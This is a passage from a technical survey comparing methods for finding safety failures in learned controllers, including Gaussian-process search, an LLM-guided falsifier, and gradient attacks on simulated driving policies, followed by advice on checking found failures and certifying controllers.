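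| Neural position controller (NNx) | 1.0 | 192.3 | none |
| Steam condenser (SC) | none | 45.1 | none |

The methods being compared receive different amounts of information. A Gaussian process receives a list of numbers and a margin. The prompt also includes the written requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, the output values at several times, and the moment that determined the margin. For the speed requirement, the names alone are nearly enough to find a violation, because anyone who knows what a throttle and a brake do would start with full throttle and no braking, and this input does break the limit.

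Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured the value of the extra information by removing it and testing a smaller model, gpt-5-nano. With only numbered variables and margins, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average for the speed requirement and failed in one of ten attempts. Adding the names and the requirement reduced the average to 1.4, with no failed attempts. Over all 21 requirements, however, the full prompt raised the number of successful attempts only from 128 to 138 out of 210. It mostly made successes faster, and on CC5 it reduced the number of successes from ten to seven.

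On NNx, the smaller model found a failure in its first simulation even without the names and the requirement, so their meaning cannot explain the result. The failing input is probably something simple, such as a constant signal, that a language model tends to suggest first and uniform sampling almost never produces. The speed requirement is similar, since full throttle with no braking is a corner of the input space. The corner baseline of Ramezani and colleagues broke this speed limit in five simulations on average, using a slightly different description of the pedals. Some of the language model's advantage would therefore disappear if every search began with a few extreme and constant inputs. These benchmarks have also been public for years, so the model's training data may have included discussions of them.

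On the neural network controllers, LLM-Falsifier did well only on NNx. It did worse than random sampling on NN, and it never found a failure in the steam condenser or in a third version of the position requirement. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest that the method works best when signal names reveal what causes what.

### A trained driving policy

Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, tested a simulated car with a neural network controller. The network was trained by reinforcement learning to steer along a winding track using a 100-by-50-pixel sensor image. The search placed three round obstacles on the track to make the car collide.

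The perturbation has six variables, two coordinates for each of three obstacles. For the Bayesian search, Elimelech and colleagues replaced each obstacle's usual coordinates with its distance along the track and its closeness to the right edge, which turned the curved track into a box. They used the distance to a collision as the score and the default settings of a standard software package for everything else.

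They also tried a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters its best scenes, and a method of their own called meta-planning. Meta-planning alters part of a scene it has already tested and resumes the simulation from the moment the car's observations would first differ. The table gives the effort before the first collision, averaged over 20 repeats.

| Method | Scenes tested | Controller calls |
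|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Meta-planning, no guidance | 135 | 7,192 |
| Meta-planning, fully guided | 89 | 4,524 |

Bayesian optimisation needed an average of 123 scenes to find a collision, about a third fewer than the 182 needed by random sampling. This is a modest reduction for a problem with only six variables, and 20 repeats are too few to be sure of it. When each random scene has the same small chance of causing a collision, the standard deviation of the number of scenes needed is about as large as the average, so the average of 182 has a standard error of about 41. If the Bayesian results vary to a similar degree, their average has a standard error of about 28, and the difference of 59 is only about 1.2 times its own standard error.

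The last column shows that the number of queries can be a poor measure of how much computation a search needs. Unguided meta-planning tested more scenes than Bayesian optimisation but called the controller less often, because it didn't simulate every scene from the beginning. A Bayesian search could also save time by stopping each run at the first collision, but the score would no longer show how severe the failure might have become.

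Some work on newer robot policies does not use a surrogate. Zhao and colleagues used CMA-ES for their vision-language-action policies, and the results for the simulated car give little indication of how a Gaussian process would do on that problem.

### Making the comparison fair

Every method should get the same number of queries, including any used to start the search. Ramezani and colleagues start each Bayesian search with two random runs per variable, which makes 80 for a problem with 40 variables. But on two such problems, they report averages of only 13 and 6 simulations for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Either the averages leave out the initial runs, or random runs found the failures before the surrogate was used. On the problem with an average of 13, TuRBO averaged 87 after the same kind of start, which suggests that the initial runs were left out. If so, ordinary Bayesian optimisation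 needed an average of about 93 simulations there, against 3 for the corner baseline.

Computing time matters as well. Suppose random sampling needs $N_r$ queries and a guided search needs $N_g$, each simulation takes $t$ seconds, and the guided search takes $c$ seconds to choose each query. The guided search finishes sooner if

$$t > \frac{c\,N_g}{N_r - N_g}.$$

For the driving policy, reducing the number of queries from 182 to 123 saves time only if a simulation takes at least twice as long as choosing a query. On the automatic transmission, LLM-Falsifier took about 82 seconds per iteration. It needed 3.3 simulations for the requirement about low engine speed, compared with 74.4 for random sampling, so it saves time only if each simulation lasts more than about four seconds. Running the random tests in parallel would raise that threshold.

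A fair comparison also needs many repeats with different random seeds. With 20 attempts, success rates of 35 and 45 per cent mean seven and nine successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ARCH-COMP's ten attempts per requirement give even less certainty.

Averages over successful attempts can also be misleading, because they leave out the simulations spent on failed ones. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ after $\bar S$ simulations on average, and a failed attempt uses the full allowance of $N$, then a tester who keeps starting again will need

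$$\bar S + \frac{1-p}{p}\,N$$

simulations on average to find one failure. On the 40-variable version of CC4, TuRBO with Thompson sampling averaged 620 simulations in its successful attempts and TuRBO with the confidence bound averaged 717. But their success rates were 45 and 95 per cent, so the full costs are about 1,840 and 770.

The same formula helps compare methods with different simulation allowances. On the competition's version of CC4, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in five of ten attempts and ranked third, behind FReaK, which succeeded in all ten. LLM-Falsifier's successes took 58.6 simulations on average and its failures used 100, so it needed about 159 simulations per success, slightly fewer than FReaK's 177. Ranking by success rate first therefore penalised LLM-Falsifier for its smaller allowance.

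The random baseline should include some corners, which are tests with every variable at its upper or lower limit. Uniform sampling almost never sets ten variables to their limits at once, so it is a weak baseline when the worst cases are at corners. If a surrogate-guided search beats only uniform sampling, its advantage may come entirely from testing extreme inputs.

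## Comparison with gradient-based attacks

Testers who have the controller's weights and a differentiable simulator, or a usable approximation of one, can calculate how to change a perturbation to lower the margin instead of inferring it from past runs. In the two driving studies below, gradient-based search did better overall than Bayesian optimisation, although the best method in each study left out part of the gradient.

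### One signed step, or several

Let $g$ be the gradient of the safety margin with respect to the perturbation, with one derivative for each variable. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. An $L_\infty$ budget lets each variable move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, so this sum is lowest when every variable moves by its full allowance against the sign of its derivative:

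$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Suppose a perturbation has three variables and a budget of 0.1, the unperturbed run has a margin of 0.30, and the gradient there is (−2.0, 0.5, −0.1). The step is then (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted margin is

$$0.30 - 0.1 \times (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.04.$$

The third variable moves as far as the first, although its effect is only a twentieth as large, because an $L_\infty$ budget limits each variable separately. An $L_2$ budget of 0.1 would give most of the movement to the first variable, with a step of (0.097, −0.024, 0.005) and a predicted margin of 0.09. Both predictions assume a constant slope, so the tester still has to run the perturbation to learn its real margin.

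Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, give the formula for maximising a loss. For minimising a margin it becomes

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\varphi(\delta_t))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ clips every variable to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. With a step size of 0.04, the first step in the example leads to (0.04, −0.04, 0.04). Suppose the second derivative is negative there and stays negative. The next step leads to (0.08, 0, 0.08), and the third to (0.12, 0.04, 0.12), which the projection clips to (0.10, 0.04, 0.10). FGSM could not have found this perturbation, because it always ends at a corner of the box unless some derivative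 is exactly zero. The clipping does no harm here, since there is no surrogate for it to confuse.

### One action or the whole run

Gradient-based attacks come from work on image classifiers, where the network's output is the result being tested. A controller issues hundreds of commands in a run, so the tester has to choose between attacking a single command and attacking the closed loop. Attacking a single command is easier. Given a controller $\pi$ and an observation $o$, the attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises $\|\pi(o+\delta) - \pi(o)\|$, which requires the controller's weights but no simulator. Attacking the closed loop means minimising the margin of the whole run, so the gradient has to pass through the simulator as well.

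A simple car shows why the two can disagree. The car has drifted $e_t$ metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step its controller removes a fifth of the drift. An altered steering command adds a shift of $w_t$ metres:

$$e_{t+1} = 0.8\,e_t + w_t.$$

The car fails if it drifts more than 0.6 metres.

| Shift from altered steering | Largest drift (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m, once | 0.50 | 0.10 |
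| 0.15 m at every step, alternating left and right | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.15 m at every step, always to the right | 0.75 | −0.15 |

The single large change does no lasting harm, because the drift shrinks to 5 centimetres within about ten steps. The small constant shift takes the car out of its lane at the eighth step. The gradient of the whole run can distinguish the last two rows, but an attack on single outputs cannot, because both rows alter every command by the same amount. A shift made $j$ steps before the end changes the final drift by $0.8^j$ times the shift's size. This factor is positive, so a signed step pushes every shift in the same direction.

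A single-output attack is still a cheap source of candidates to simulate.

### What a gradient adds to a run

A black-box run returns one number, while a differentiated run also returns that number's derivative with respect to every variable. That gives 29 derivatives for a push on the Ant and 100 for the braking car's sensor readings. The braking car is close to the ideal case for a gradient because its position is nearly a weighted sum of the readings. One gradient gives the sign of every weight, so one signed step sets all 100 readings to their worst values. Measuring the same slopes without derivatives would take 101 runs.

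Automatic differentiation computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass. This typically takes a few times as much computation as the run itself, however many variables there are, although the program has to store the run's intermediate states. The advantage over a black-box search therefore grows with the number of variables.

Estimating the gradient from black-box runs loses most of this advantage. One common estimate, which Cheng and colleagues describe, tries $q$ random directions $u_i$ and averages them, weighting each by the slope along it:

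$$\nabla\varphi(\delta) \approx \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{\varphi(\delta + s\,u_i) - \varphi(\delta)}{s}\,u_i,$$

where $s$ is a small distance. With 100 variables and 10 directions, the estimate typically points about 73 degrees away from the true gradient, and at 90 degrees it would be useless. On small images from the CIFAR-10 collection, an attack built on this estimate fooled three classifiers in 83 to 88 per cent of attempts and averaged 223 to 254 queries when it succeeded. Bayesian optimisation succeeded in over 99 per cent of attempts, with averages of 81 to 93 queries.

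A true gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one perturbation. PGD follows the slope to a nearby low point and, if the margin there is positive, stops even if a failure lies elsewhere in the box. Restarting from random points helps, but each restart ignores the results of the others, whereas a Gaussian process uses every earlier run to choose the next. This is an advantage with six variables, but it is doubtful with 100, where Bayesian searches also tend to stay near their best result. A gradient is no better than a Gaussian process at revealing a fall that occurs only within a narrow range of perturbations.

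### Rectangles on a road

The most direct comparison is in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Boloor and colleagues, 2020), which continues the work on painted road lines. They attacked a neural network that turns camera images into steering angles in the CARLA simulator by painting one to five rectangles on the road. Each rectangle had four shape parameters (rotation, width, length and sideways position) and three colour parameters, so five rectangles had 35 parameters.

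CARLA supplies no derivatives, so they replaced its renderer during the search with one that does:

1. Drive the car along the clean road three times, once normally, once with random nudges to the left and once with random nudges to the right, and record the camera frames.
2. For every frame, work out which pixel shows which point of the road, and how the lighting changes a painted colour.
3. Draw the rectangles onto the recorded frames. A pixel inside a rectangle takes the adjusted paint colour, and every other pixel keeps its recorded value.
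4. Feed the frames to the network and differentiate its steering angles, first with respect to the pixels and then with respect to the rectangles.
5. Adjust the rectangles to push the steering as far as possible from its normal values.

A rectangle's edge either covers a pixel or misses it, so the picture does not change smoothly with the rectangle's width. The slope was therefore estimated by drawing each frame at two neighbouring widths and taking the difference, and likewise for the other shape parameters.

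Step 2 accounts for nearly all the simulation. It used 12 runs with calibration marks for each of the three drives and 22 runs with the road painted in different colours. The three clean drives bring the total to 61 simulator calls. The gradient search made 1,000 gradient steps from four random starts without calling CARLA. The Bayesian search, which followed the set-up of Boloor and colleagues, called CARLA 1,000 times, including 400 times for random patterns. It took 7 to 25 hours per scenario, while the gradient method took at most 2.5 hours, including calibration.

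The gradient in step 4 leaves out the closed loop. It measures how the rectangles change the steering on fixed recordings, but a car that starts to swerve would see different frames and steer back. The nudged drives are meant to compensate by including views from a car that is already off course. With five rectangles, Yang and colleagues found that the average penalty for traffic infractions was 4.17 when they used only the normal drive and 6.65 when they used all three, while the average deviation from the normal path rose only from 1.23 to 1.33. A pattern optimised without accounting for the car's recovery can therefore move the car almost as far but cause much less harm.

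They compared the two methods on 40 scenarios in which the car drove without infractions on a clean road. They measured path deviation as the distance from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other, so a car that takes the right path faster than usual scores zero. To measure the infraction penalty, they added other cars and pedestrians and averaged the results over ten runs. The penalty was 2 points for leaving the lane, 6 for hitting a vehicle or fixed object, and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. The last column for each measure gives the percentage of scenarios in which the gradient method matched or beat the Bayesian search.

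| Rectangles | Parameters | Deviation: Bayesian | Gradient | Matched or beat | Penalty: Bayesian | Gradient | Matched or beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black | 4 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 53% | 3.85 | 4.25 | 80% |
| 1 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 45% | 4.30 | 5.20 | 69% |
| 2 | 14 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 70% | 4.55 | 5.16 | 76% |
| 3 | 21 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 78% | 4.53 | 6.04 | 74% |
| 4 | 28 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 90% | 3.79 | 6.35 | 81% |
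| 5 | 35 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 82% | 4.73 | 6.65 | 80% |

With one rectangle, the gradient method's average deviation was only slightly higher than the Bayesian search's, and when that rectangle was coloured, the gradient method matched or beat the Bayesian search in only 45 per cent of scenarios. Yang and colleagues write that their patterns were at least as successful in more than 70 per cent of cases in all settings, but their own figures include 45, 53 and 69 per cent. The percentages for penalties also overstate how often the gradient method won, because they include ties. On left turns with one black rectangle, the gradient method matched or beat the Bayesian search 76 per cent of the time but had the lower average penalty, 4.15 against 4.70. The Bayesian search had an equal or higher average penalty on left turns for every pattern except five rectangles.

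With four or five rectangles, the gradient method did far better than the Bayesian search. The Bayesian results hardly improved as rectangles were added, although five rectangles can reproduce almost any pattern that one can, for instance by overlapping completely. The Bayesian search failed to find patterns that were worse for the controller. It used none of the remedies for many variables, such as trust regions or length scales that grow with the dimension, so these results show what an ordinary search of that period missed. A current search might do considerably better.

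The choice of score may also have put the Bayesian search at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues used the same score for both methods, based on the sum of the changes in steering angle. The sum is a fair guide on fixed recordings, where the car never steers back. The car does steer back in the full simulations used by the Bayesian search, so there the sum has the weakness that Boloor and colleagues' experiments revealed, most clearly on straight roads. The Bayesian search also did worst on straight roads in this comparison, with an average penalty of 1.69 for five rectangles, against 4.86 for the gradient method.

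Even after these allowances, the gradient-based attack needs far fewer simulator calls. But it also needs the network's weights and a hand-built renderer, which works because the perturbation is flat paint on a flat road. Adding a pothole or a pedestrian would require a new renderer, whereas the Bayesian search would need only a new list of variables.

### Steering the other cars

A second comparison is with *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022), which searched for movements of other cars that make a learned driving policy collide. It varied the steering and acceleration of each other car at 80 time steps, so the search had 160, 320 or 640 variables with one, two or four other cars.

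Hanselmann and colleagues used a score equal to the average distance between the tested car and the nearest other car, plus penalties if the other cars left the road or came close to hitting each other. A simple set of equations, the kinematic bicycle model, turned steering and acceleration into position, heading and speed, and the gradient passed through only those equations. The tested car reacted to the traffic in every run, but the gradient calculation held those reactions fixed, so it did not require the policy's weights or a differentiable camera. They also tried the full gradient, which follows the reactions through the policy and the rendering of its input.

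Each method ran on 80 routes with each of three numbers of cars, and had 180 seconds on one graphics processor per case. The table gives the results over all 240 cases.

| Method | Collision rate | GPU-seconds to reach 50% collisions | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 66.67% | 9.66 | 1.38 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.00% | 14.34 | 1.73 |
| CMA-ES | 68.33% | 8.17 | 1.40 |
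| Gradient, full | 75.83% | 16.14 | 3.27 |
| Gradient, other cars' motion only | 82.50% | 7.78 | 1.90 |

Bayesian optimisation caused 156 collisions and random search caused 160. It is unsurprising that Bayesian optimisation did no better, because 180 seconds allowed only about 100 runs in a space of at least 160 dimensions. The partial-gradient method caused 198 collisions. Each of its iterations took half a second (38 per cent) longer than one of random search, but returned hundreds of derivatives. With four other cars, the setting with the most variables, it reached a 50 per cent collision rate in 6.40 seconds, compared with 22.12 seconds for Bayesian optimisation. Estimated gradients again did badly. A method that calculated them from differences between runs caused collisions in only 29.58 per cent of cases.

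The full gradient did worse than the partial one, which Hanselmann and colleagues attribute to its being slower to compute. It completed about 55 iterations in the time the partial gradient took to complete 95. They expect the part that the partial gradient omits to matter more as policies become harder to attack. The partial gradient also worked on a second policy, TransFuser, whose camera and laser inputs came from CARLA's ordinary graphics engine. TransFuser collided in about 80 per cent of scenarios containing four other cars. A tester without the controller's weights can therefore still use a gradient if the perturbation acts through something with known equations.

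### When the gradient misleads

Gradient-based attacks can miss a controller's dangerous inputs when the gradient is zero or points away from them. Suppose the controller rounds each sensor reading to the nearest 0.1. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM computes a step of zero and the tester sees only the safe, unperturbed run. A black-box search doesn't use the derivative, so it can still find a dangerous input by changing the reading by more than 0.05. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues showed that many published defences for image classifiers similarly masked the gradient without removing the harmful inputs. They broke such defences by substituting a smooth operation for the masking one when computing derivatives. A tester can do the same for rounding by treating its output as equal to its input in the derivative calculation.

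Masked gradients can make a controller look robust when it isn't, so every gradient-based test should include some black-box runs. If random or Bayesian testing finds a lower margin under the same budget, either the gradients are masked or the gradient search is stuck.

Long runs cause the opposite problem. In the earlier example, where differences grow by 2 per cent per step, the gradient over 1,000 steps predicts that a push of 0.0075 metres moves the robot by 3,000 kilometres. If the robot can move by only about a metre, the prediction fails for any push larger than a few billionths of a metre. Signed steps hide this failure, because PGD moves by the same $\eta$ whether a derivative is 0.4 or 400 million. After enough growth, even the sign may be wrong for a push of realistic size. Paulus and colleagues found that stiff contacts add further errors.

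Neither driving study involved these conditions. The gradient for the rectangles did not propagate between frames, and the gradient for the traffic propagated through only 80 time steps of smooth motion. The results are therefore weak evidence that gradients would beat Bayesian optimisation on a walking robot with 1,000 time steps and two feet that strike the ground.

Smooth motion can still produce a misleading gradient. In *ReGentS*, Yin, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) applied the traffic method in a simulator based on recorded real driving and studied its gradients. When another car was ahead of the tested car and faced slightly away from it, the gradient steered that car further away. The effect grew with each step, and the car swung from side to side, although it could have caused a collision just by braking. The gradient also steered cars behind the tested car into line with it, causing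 rear-end collisions that the tested car could hardly avoid.

They also found that the search could get stuck on whichever car it chose in the first iteration. The score uses the distance to the nearest car, and the derivatives of that distance are zero for all cars but the nearest. With four other cars, 480 of the 640 derivatives are zero. In one scene, the search kept targeting a stopped car while another was turning across the junction. A safety margin has the same weakness because it is a minimum over time, so its gradient comes only from the worst moment.

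A common remedy replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation, as Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, do:

$$\min(a_1,\dots,a_m) \approx -\frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-k a_i}.$$

Every entry then has a non-zero derivative. A larger $k$ gives a closer approximation, but it is always too low. For margins of 0.2 and 0.3, the approximation is −0.10 with $k = 2$ and 0.20 with $k = 50$. The first value looks like a failure although both margins are positive, so the tester has to recompute the exact margin before reporting anything.

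### Gradients for a black box

A tester without access to a system's gradient may have access to a similar system. For a controller, this could be an earlier version, a network trained on the same task, or a cheaper simulator. Cheng and colleagues use such a substitute to improve a Gaussian process. They call it a surrogate model, but it is separate from the Gaussian process. Its prediction $f'(\delta)$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, replaces the constant prior mean:

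$$\mu(\delta) = \lambda f'(\delta) + \mathbf{k}(\delta)^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \lambda\mathbf{f}').$$

Here $\mathbf{f}'$ contains the substitute's predictions for the perturbations already tried. The Gaussian process now only has to learn the difference between the two systems, and the standard deviation stays the same.

In the sensor example, the two recorded margins were 0.60 at an offset of −0.5 and 0.20 at 0.5. Suppose a cheaper simulator gives 0.55 and 0.25 there, and −0.05 at an offset of 1. It was 0.05 too low at one point and 0.05 too high at the other. With $\lambda = 1$, the prediction at 1 becomes

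$$-0.05 + 0.64 \times 0.0010 - 0.64 \times 0.0546 = -0.08,$$

where the constant prior mean of 0.4 gave 0.26. The next query would probably have gone to the same place, but with more variables a good substitute points to a region that the search might not otherwise visit. The tester can also differentiate the substitute freely when looking for the lowest bound.

A bad substitute is worse than none, because the regret bound depends on the RKHS norm of $f - \lambda f'$. The bound shrinks to zero when the prior is exact, but in high dimensions the difference between two unrelated functions usually has a larger norm than either function. Cheng and colleagues therefore fit $\lambda$ along with the other settings by maximising the likelihood of the recorded results, so that the weight falls when the substitute predicts badly.

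In their experiments on CIFAR-10, adding the substitute cut the average number of queries from 81–93 to 14–19, and every attack succeeded. The median was 11 queries, ten of them random, so a typical attack succeeded on the first query chosen with the substitute's help. On larger ImageNet images, the target and the substitute were less alike. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation had success rates of 89, 98 and 78 per cent on three classifiers. Adding the substitute with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 lowered these to 61, 79 and 44 per cent, but fitting $\lambda$ gave 91, 99 and 84 per cent. All these attacks were on image classifiers or models that describe images, so the benefit in a closed loop is plausible but untested. The method takes little extra work to try if a second simulator already exists.

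Another option is to learn a copy of the system from its own runs and attack the copy. Kötz and colleagues did this for the neural position controller from the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, which holds a magnet at a chosen height above a coil:

1. Run the real system once with an input that jumps between its limits, and record the whole trajectory.
2. Train a neural network to predict how the magnet's position and speed change from moment to moment.
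3. Find a short formula that imitates the network, because an optimiser can differentiate it exactly and quickly.
4. Use the gradient to find an input that makes the formula violate the requirement.
5. Run that input on the real system. If the real system passes, add the trajectory to the data and return to step 2.

They made ten attempts at each requirement, with up to ten real runs per attempt. All attempts succeeded for the tight and loose tolerances, averaging 3.0 and 2.4 real runs respectively. For the third requirement, NNx, six attempts succeeded, averaging 4.8. Including the runs used in failed attempts, finding one violation of NNx took about 11.5 real runs. In the 2024 competition, a tool that used Bayesian optimisation with trust regions needed 26.8 runs for the tight tolerance. On NNx, it needed 142.7 runs and succeeded in nine of ten attempts when it could choose its own input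 format, but it never succeeded with the prescribed format.

This large saving has the same source as FReaK's advantage over a Gaussian process, because the copy learns from the whole trajectory. The comparison favours FReaK in two ways. Kötz and colleagues let the input change every 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, which allows more disturbances than the prescribed format, and they took the other tools' figures from the competition without rerunning the tools. They also chose the magnet partly because its behaviour never switches between modes, which makes it easier to copy than a gearbox or a foot that hits the ground.

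Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested more systems using a cruder copy, a network that predicts the state at any given time directly from the starting state and the input. They attacked the network with FGSM, PGD and other methods, checked each result on the real system, and excluded false alarms from the next search. PGD, the fastest of these attacks, found real failures in 14 of 37 problems. The method could not express the requirements in 13 of the problems, so a fairer count is 14 of 24. Their second method, which uses no gradient, fitted a decision tree to the margins and drew random tests from its worst branch. It succeeded on 23 of the same 24 problems.

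The copies also took a lot of data and time to train. The one for the automatic transmission needed 10 million rows of simulated data and four hours of training, and PGD then broke the car's speed limit in one attempt out of ten. Ramezani and colleagues' corner baseline broke a very similar limit without any model. Kundu and colleagues reasonably point out that a trained copy can be reused for many requirements, but a tester with one requirement and a slow simulator could not generate that much data. Learning the motion from moment to moment, as Kötz and colleagues did, seems to need much less data and training.

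If the real gradient is available but unreliable over long distances, a Gaussian process can use the derivatives as extra data. Each run then adds rows to the covariance matrix, one for the margin and one for the derivative with respect to each variable. With 29 variables and 200 runs, the matrix has 6,000 rows instead of 200, and factorising it takes 27,000 times as long, about half a minute instead of a millisecond. That is acceptable when simulations take ten minutes and there are few variables, but the fitting program repeats the factorisation many times.

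### Matching the method to the system

The choice of method depends mainly on what the tester can differentiate, how many variables remain after removing the implausible ones, and how long a run takes. The limits in the table are rough. Whichever method is used, testing should start with a few corners of the input space and a few random points.

| Access | Variables | Time per run | Method to try first |
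|---|---|---|---|
| Program to run, nothing else | Any number | Milliseconds | More random points, then CMA-ES or line search |
| Program to run, nothing else | Up to about 20 | Seconds to hours | Gaussian process with a lower confidence bound |
| Program to run, nothing else | More than about 20 | Seconds to hours | Fewer variables through physical knowledge, then a Gaussian process with scaled length scales and some trust-region searches |
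| Program and a similar controller or cheaper simulator | Up to about 20 | Minutes to hours | Gaussian process with the substitute as prior mean and a fitted weight |
| Program and full recordings of smooth motion | Any number | Minutes to hours, or real hardware | Gradient search on a learned copy, rechecked on the real system |
| Program and equations for whatever the search perturbs | Hundreds | Seconds | Gradient through those equations only |
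| Controller's weights, simulator without derivatives | More than about 10 | Seconds to minutes | Gradient through an approximate renderer or simulator, rechecked in the real one |
| Weights and derivatives, short smooth runs | Any number | Any | PGD from several starting points |
| Weights and derivatives, long runs with contact | Up to about 20 | Seconds to hours | Gaussian process, with gradient steps over short stretches as extra candidates |

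## Judging a failure found and a search that finds none

A search ends either with a negative margin or with no queries left. A negative margin may come from a real weakness in the controller, or from an unlucky random seed, a faulty input file or an error in the simulator. If every margin is positive, the tester has to decide what to conclude about the perturbations the search didn't test.

### Checking a failure

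The tester should first rerun the failing perturbation with its original random seed. If the margin changes, the simulator contains randomness that the seed does not control. Physics computation, image rendering and parallel processes can cause this, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026). A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky. In the experiments in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), only 1 to 5 per cent of the tests were flaky, and the researchers discarded them. A safety tester should keep such tests if the randomness comes from the controller or its surroundings, because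 a robot that falls in three runs out of ten has a serious fault.

About ten more runs with new seeds show how often the controller fails. If it fails in all ten, its failure rate under that perturbation is at least 74 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If it fails in none, the rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. The original run should not count, because the search selected it for its low margin. Suppose every perturbation has an average margin of 0.2, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. A search of 200 queries will then record four or five negative margins by chance. Those runs are real failures, but they reflect a failure rate of about 2 per cent under every perturbation rather than a weakness at those particular ones.

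Next, the tester should load the perturbation from the saved file, recompute its size at full precision to confirm that it lies within the budget, and run it in a fresh copy of the simulator, preferably with separately written code to compute the margin. In 2021, the ARCH-COMP organisers arranged for reported inputs to be validated independently and found configuration errors and computational discrepancies, according to the *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (2021).

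The tester can then shrink the perturbation to find which parts of it the failure needs. Delta debugging, a technique from software testing, removes pieces of a failing input and keeps each removal that leaves the failure in place. For a push with 29 coordinates, the tester resets half of them to zero and reruns the robot. If it still falls, the tester leaves them at zero and continues with the other half. If it stays up, the tester restores them and tries resetting a different or smaller group. In the earlier example with a margin of $0.5 - 0.8ab$, the failure at $a = b = 1$ disappears when either variable returns to zero, so both are essential. If the tester scales both down together, the failure persists until they reach 79 per cent of their limits.

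Randomness makes shrinking unreliable. If a reduced push makes the robot fall in half of all runs, a tester who runs it only once has an even chance of seeing no fall and wrongly concluding that the removed part was essential. Five runs reduce that risk to 3 per cent. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* deals with this problem in a wheeled robot and a lift dispatcher. The lift simulator is deterministic, but the dispatcher assigns lifts with a genetic algorithm, which makes random choices.

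Tests at nearby perturbations show how large the failing region is. Twenty random points are a reasonable start, each at a distance from the failure of at most 5 per cent of the perturbation budget. If most fail, a small error in the simulator's parameters probably did not cause the failure. If none fails, the original failure may depend on a rounding error, or it may be a real but narrow weakness.

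Finally, the tester should check whether the failure is an artefact of the simulator. Halving the time step, varying the contact stiffness and watching the run for impossible behaviour, such as a foot passing through the floor, will expose many artefacts. A second simulator gives stronger evidence. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) is based on the expectation that results are more reliable where two simulators agree. But disagreement does not show which simulator is right, and two simulators may agree because they share the same simplification. For aircraft, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, suggest flying some of the simulated conditions that are safe to fly and comparing the results.

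### Several ways to fail

Finding the worst perturbation does not show how many other failures exist or whether they share its cause. A robot might fall under a hard push to the left and also under a mild sensor error. If the margin is lower for the push, a search that keeps minimising it will concentrate on pushes, and a repair based on the results may not fix the sensor problem.

Moss and colleagues measured this effect on an artificial problem with two variables and two separate square regions of failure. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process fitted to pass-or-fail results, and they use three rules to choose queries. Exploration picks the point with the greatest uncertainty, boundary refinement picks points near the predicted border between passing and failing, and failure sampling draws points from the predicted failure regions. All three favour perturbations that are likely to occur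 in operation. The table gives averages over five searches of 90 runs each. The last column is the relative error in the estimated probability of failure, which is large if the surrogate misses a region.

| Rule | Runs that failed | Error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 22% |
| All three in turn | 30% | 4% |

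Boundary refinement found about nine times as many failures as exploration but gave a far worse picture of where failures occur. Moss and colleagues explain that boundary refinement can get stuck on a single kind of failure without exploration. The number of failures found is therefore a poor measure of how well a search has covered them.

A tester who uses a lower confidence bound can look for different failures by excluding the area around each known one and searching elsewhere. The tests at nearby perturbations show how large that area should be. Shrinking each new failure helps group the results, since two failures that depend on the same few variables and break the same requirement probably share a cause. If a specification has several requirements, searching on each one separately keeps the easiest to break from using up all the queries.

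### What a positive lower bound proves

Ghosh and colleagues state when a search that has found no failure can certify a controller. If the combined lower bound from their separate models of the requirements is positive over the whole allowed set, every allowed perturbation has a positive margin with probability at least $1-p$. (They write $\delta$ for $p$.) The multiple of the standard deviation must be

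$$\sqrt{\beta_t} = \sum_i B_i + 4\sigma_n\sqrt{1 + \log(1/p) + \sum_i I_i}.$$

Here $B_i$ is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of requirement $i$, $\sigma_n$ is a bound on the noise, and $I_i$ is the information that the earlier queries provided about that requirement. With two requirements, $B_i = 1$ for each, $\sigma_n = 0.1$, $p = 0.05$ and 10 nats of information in total, the multiple is 3.5.

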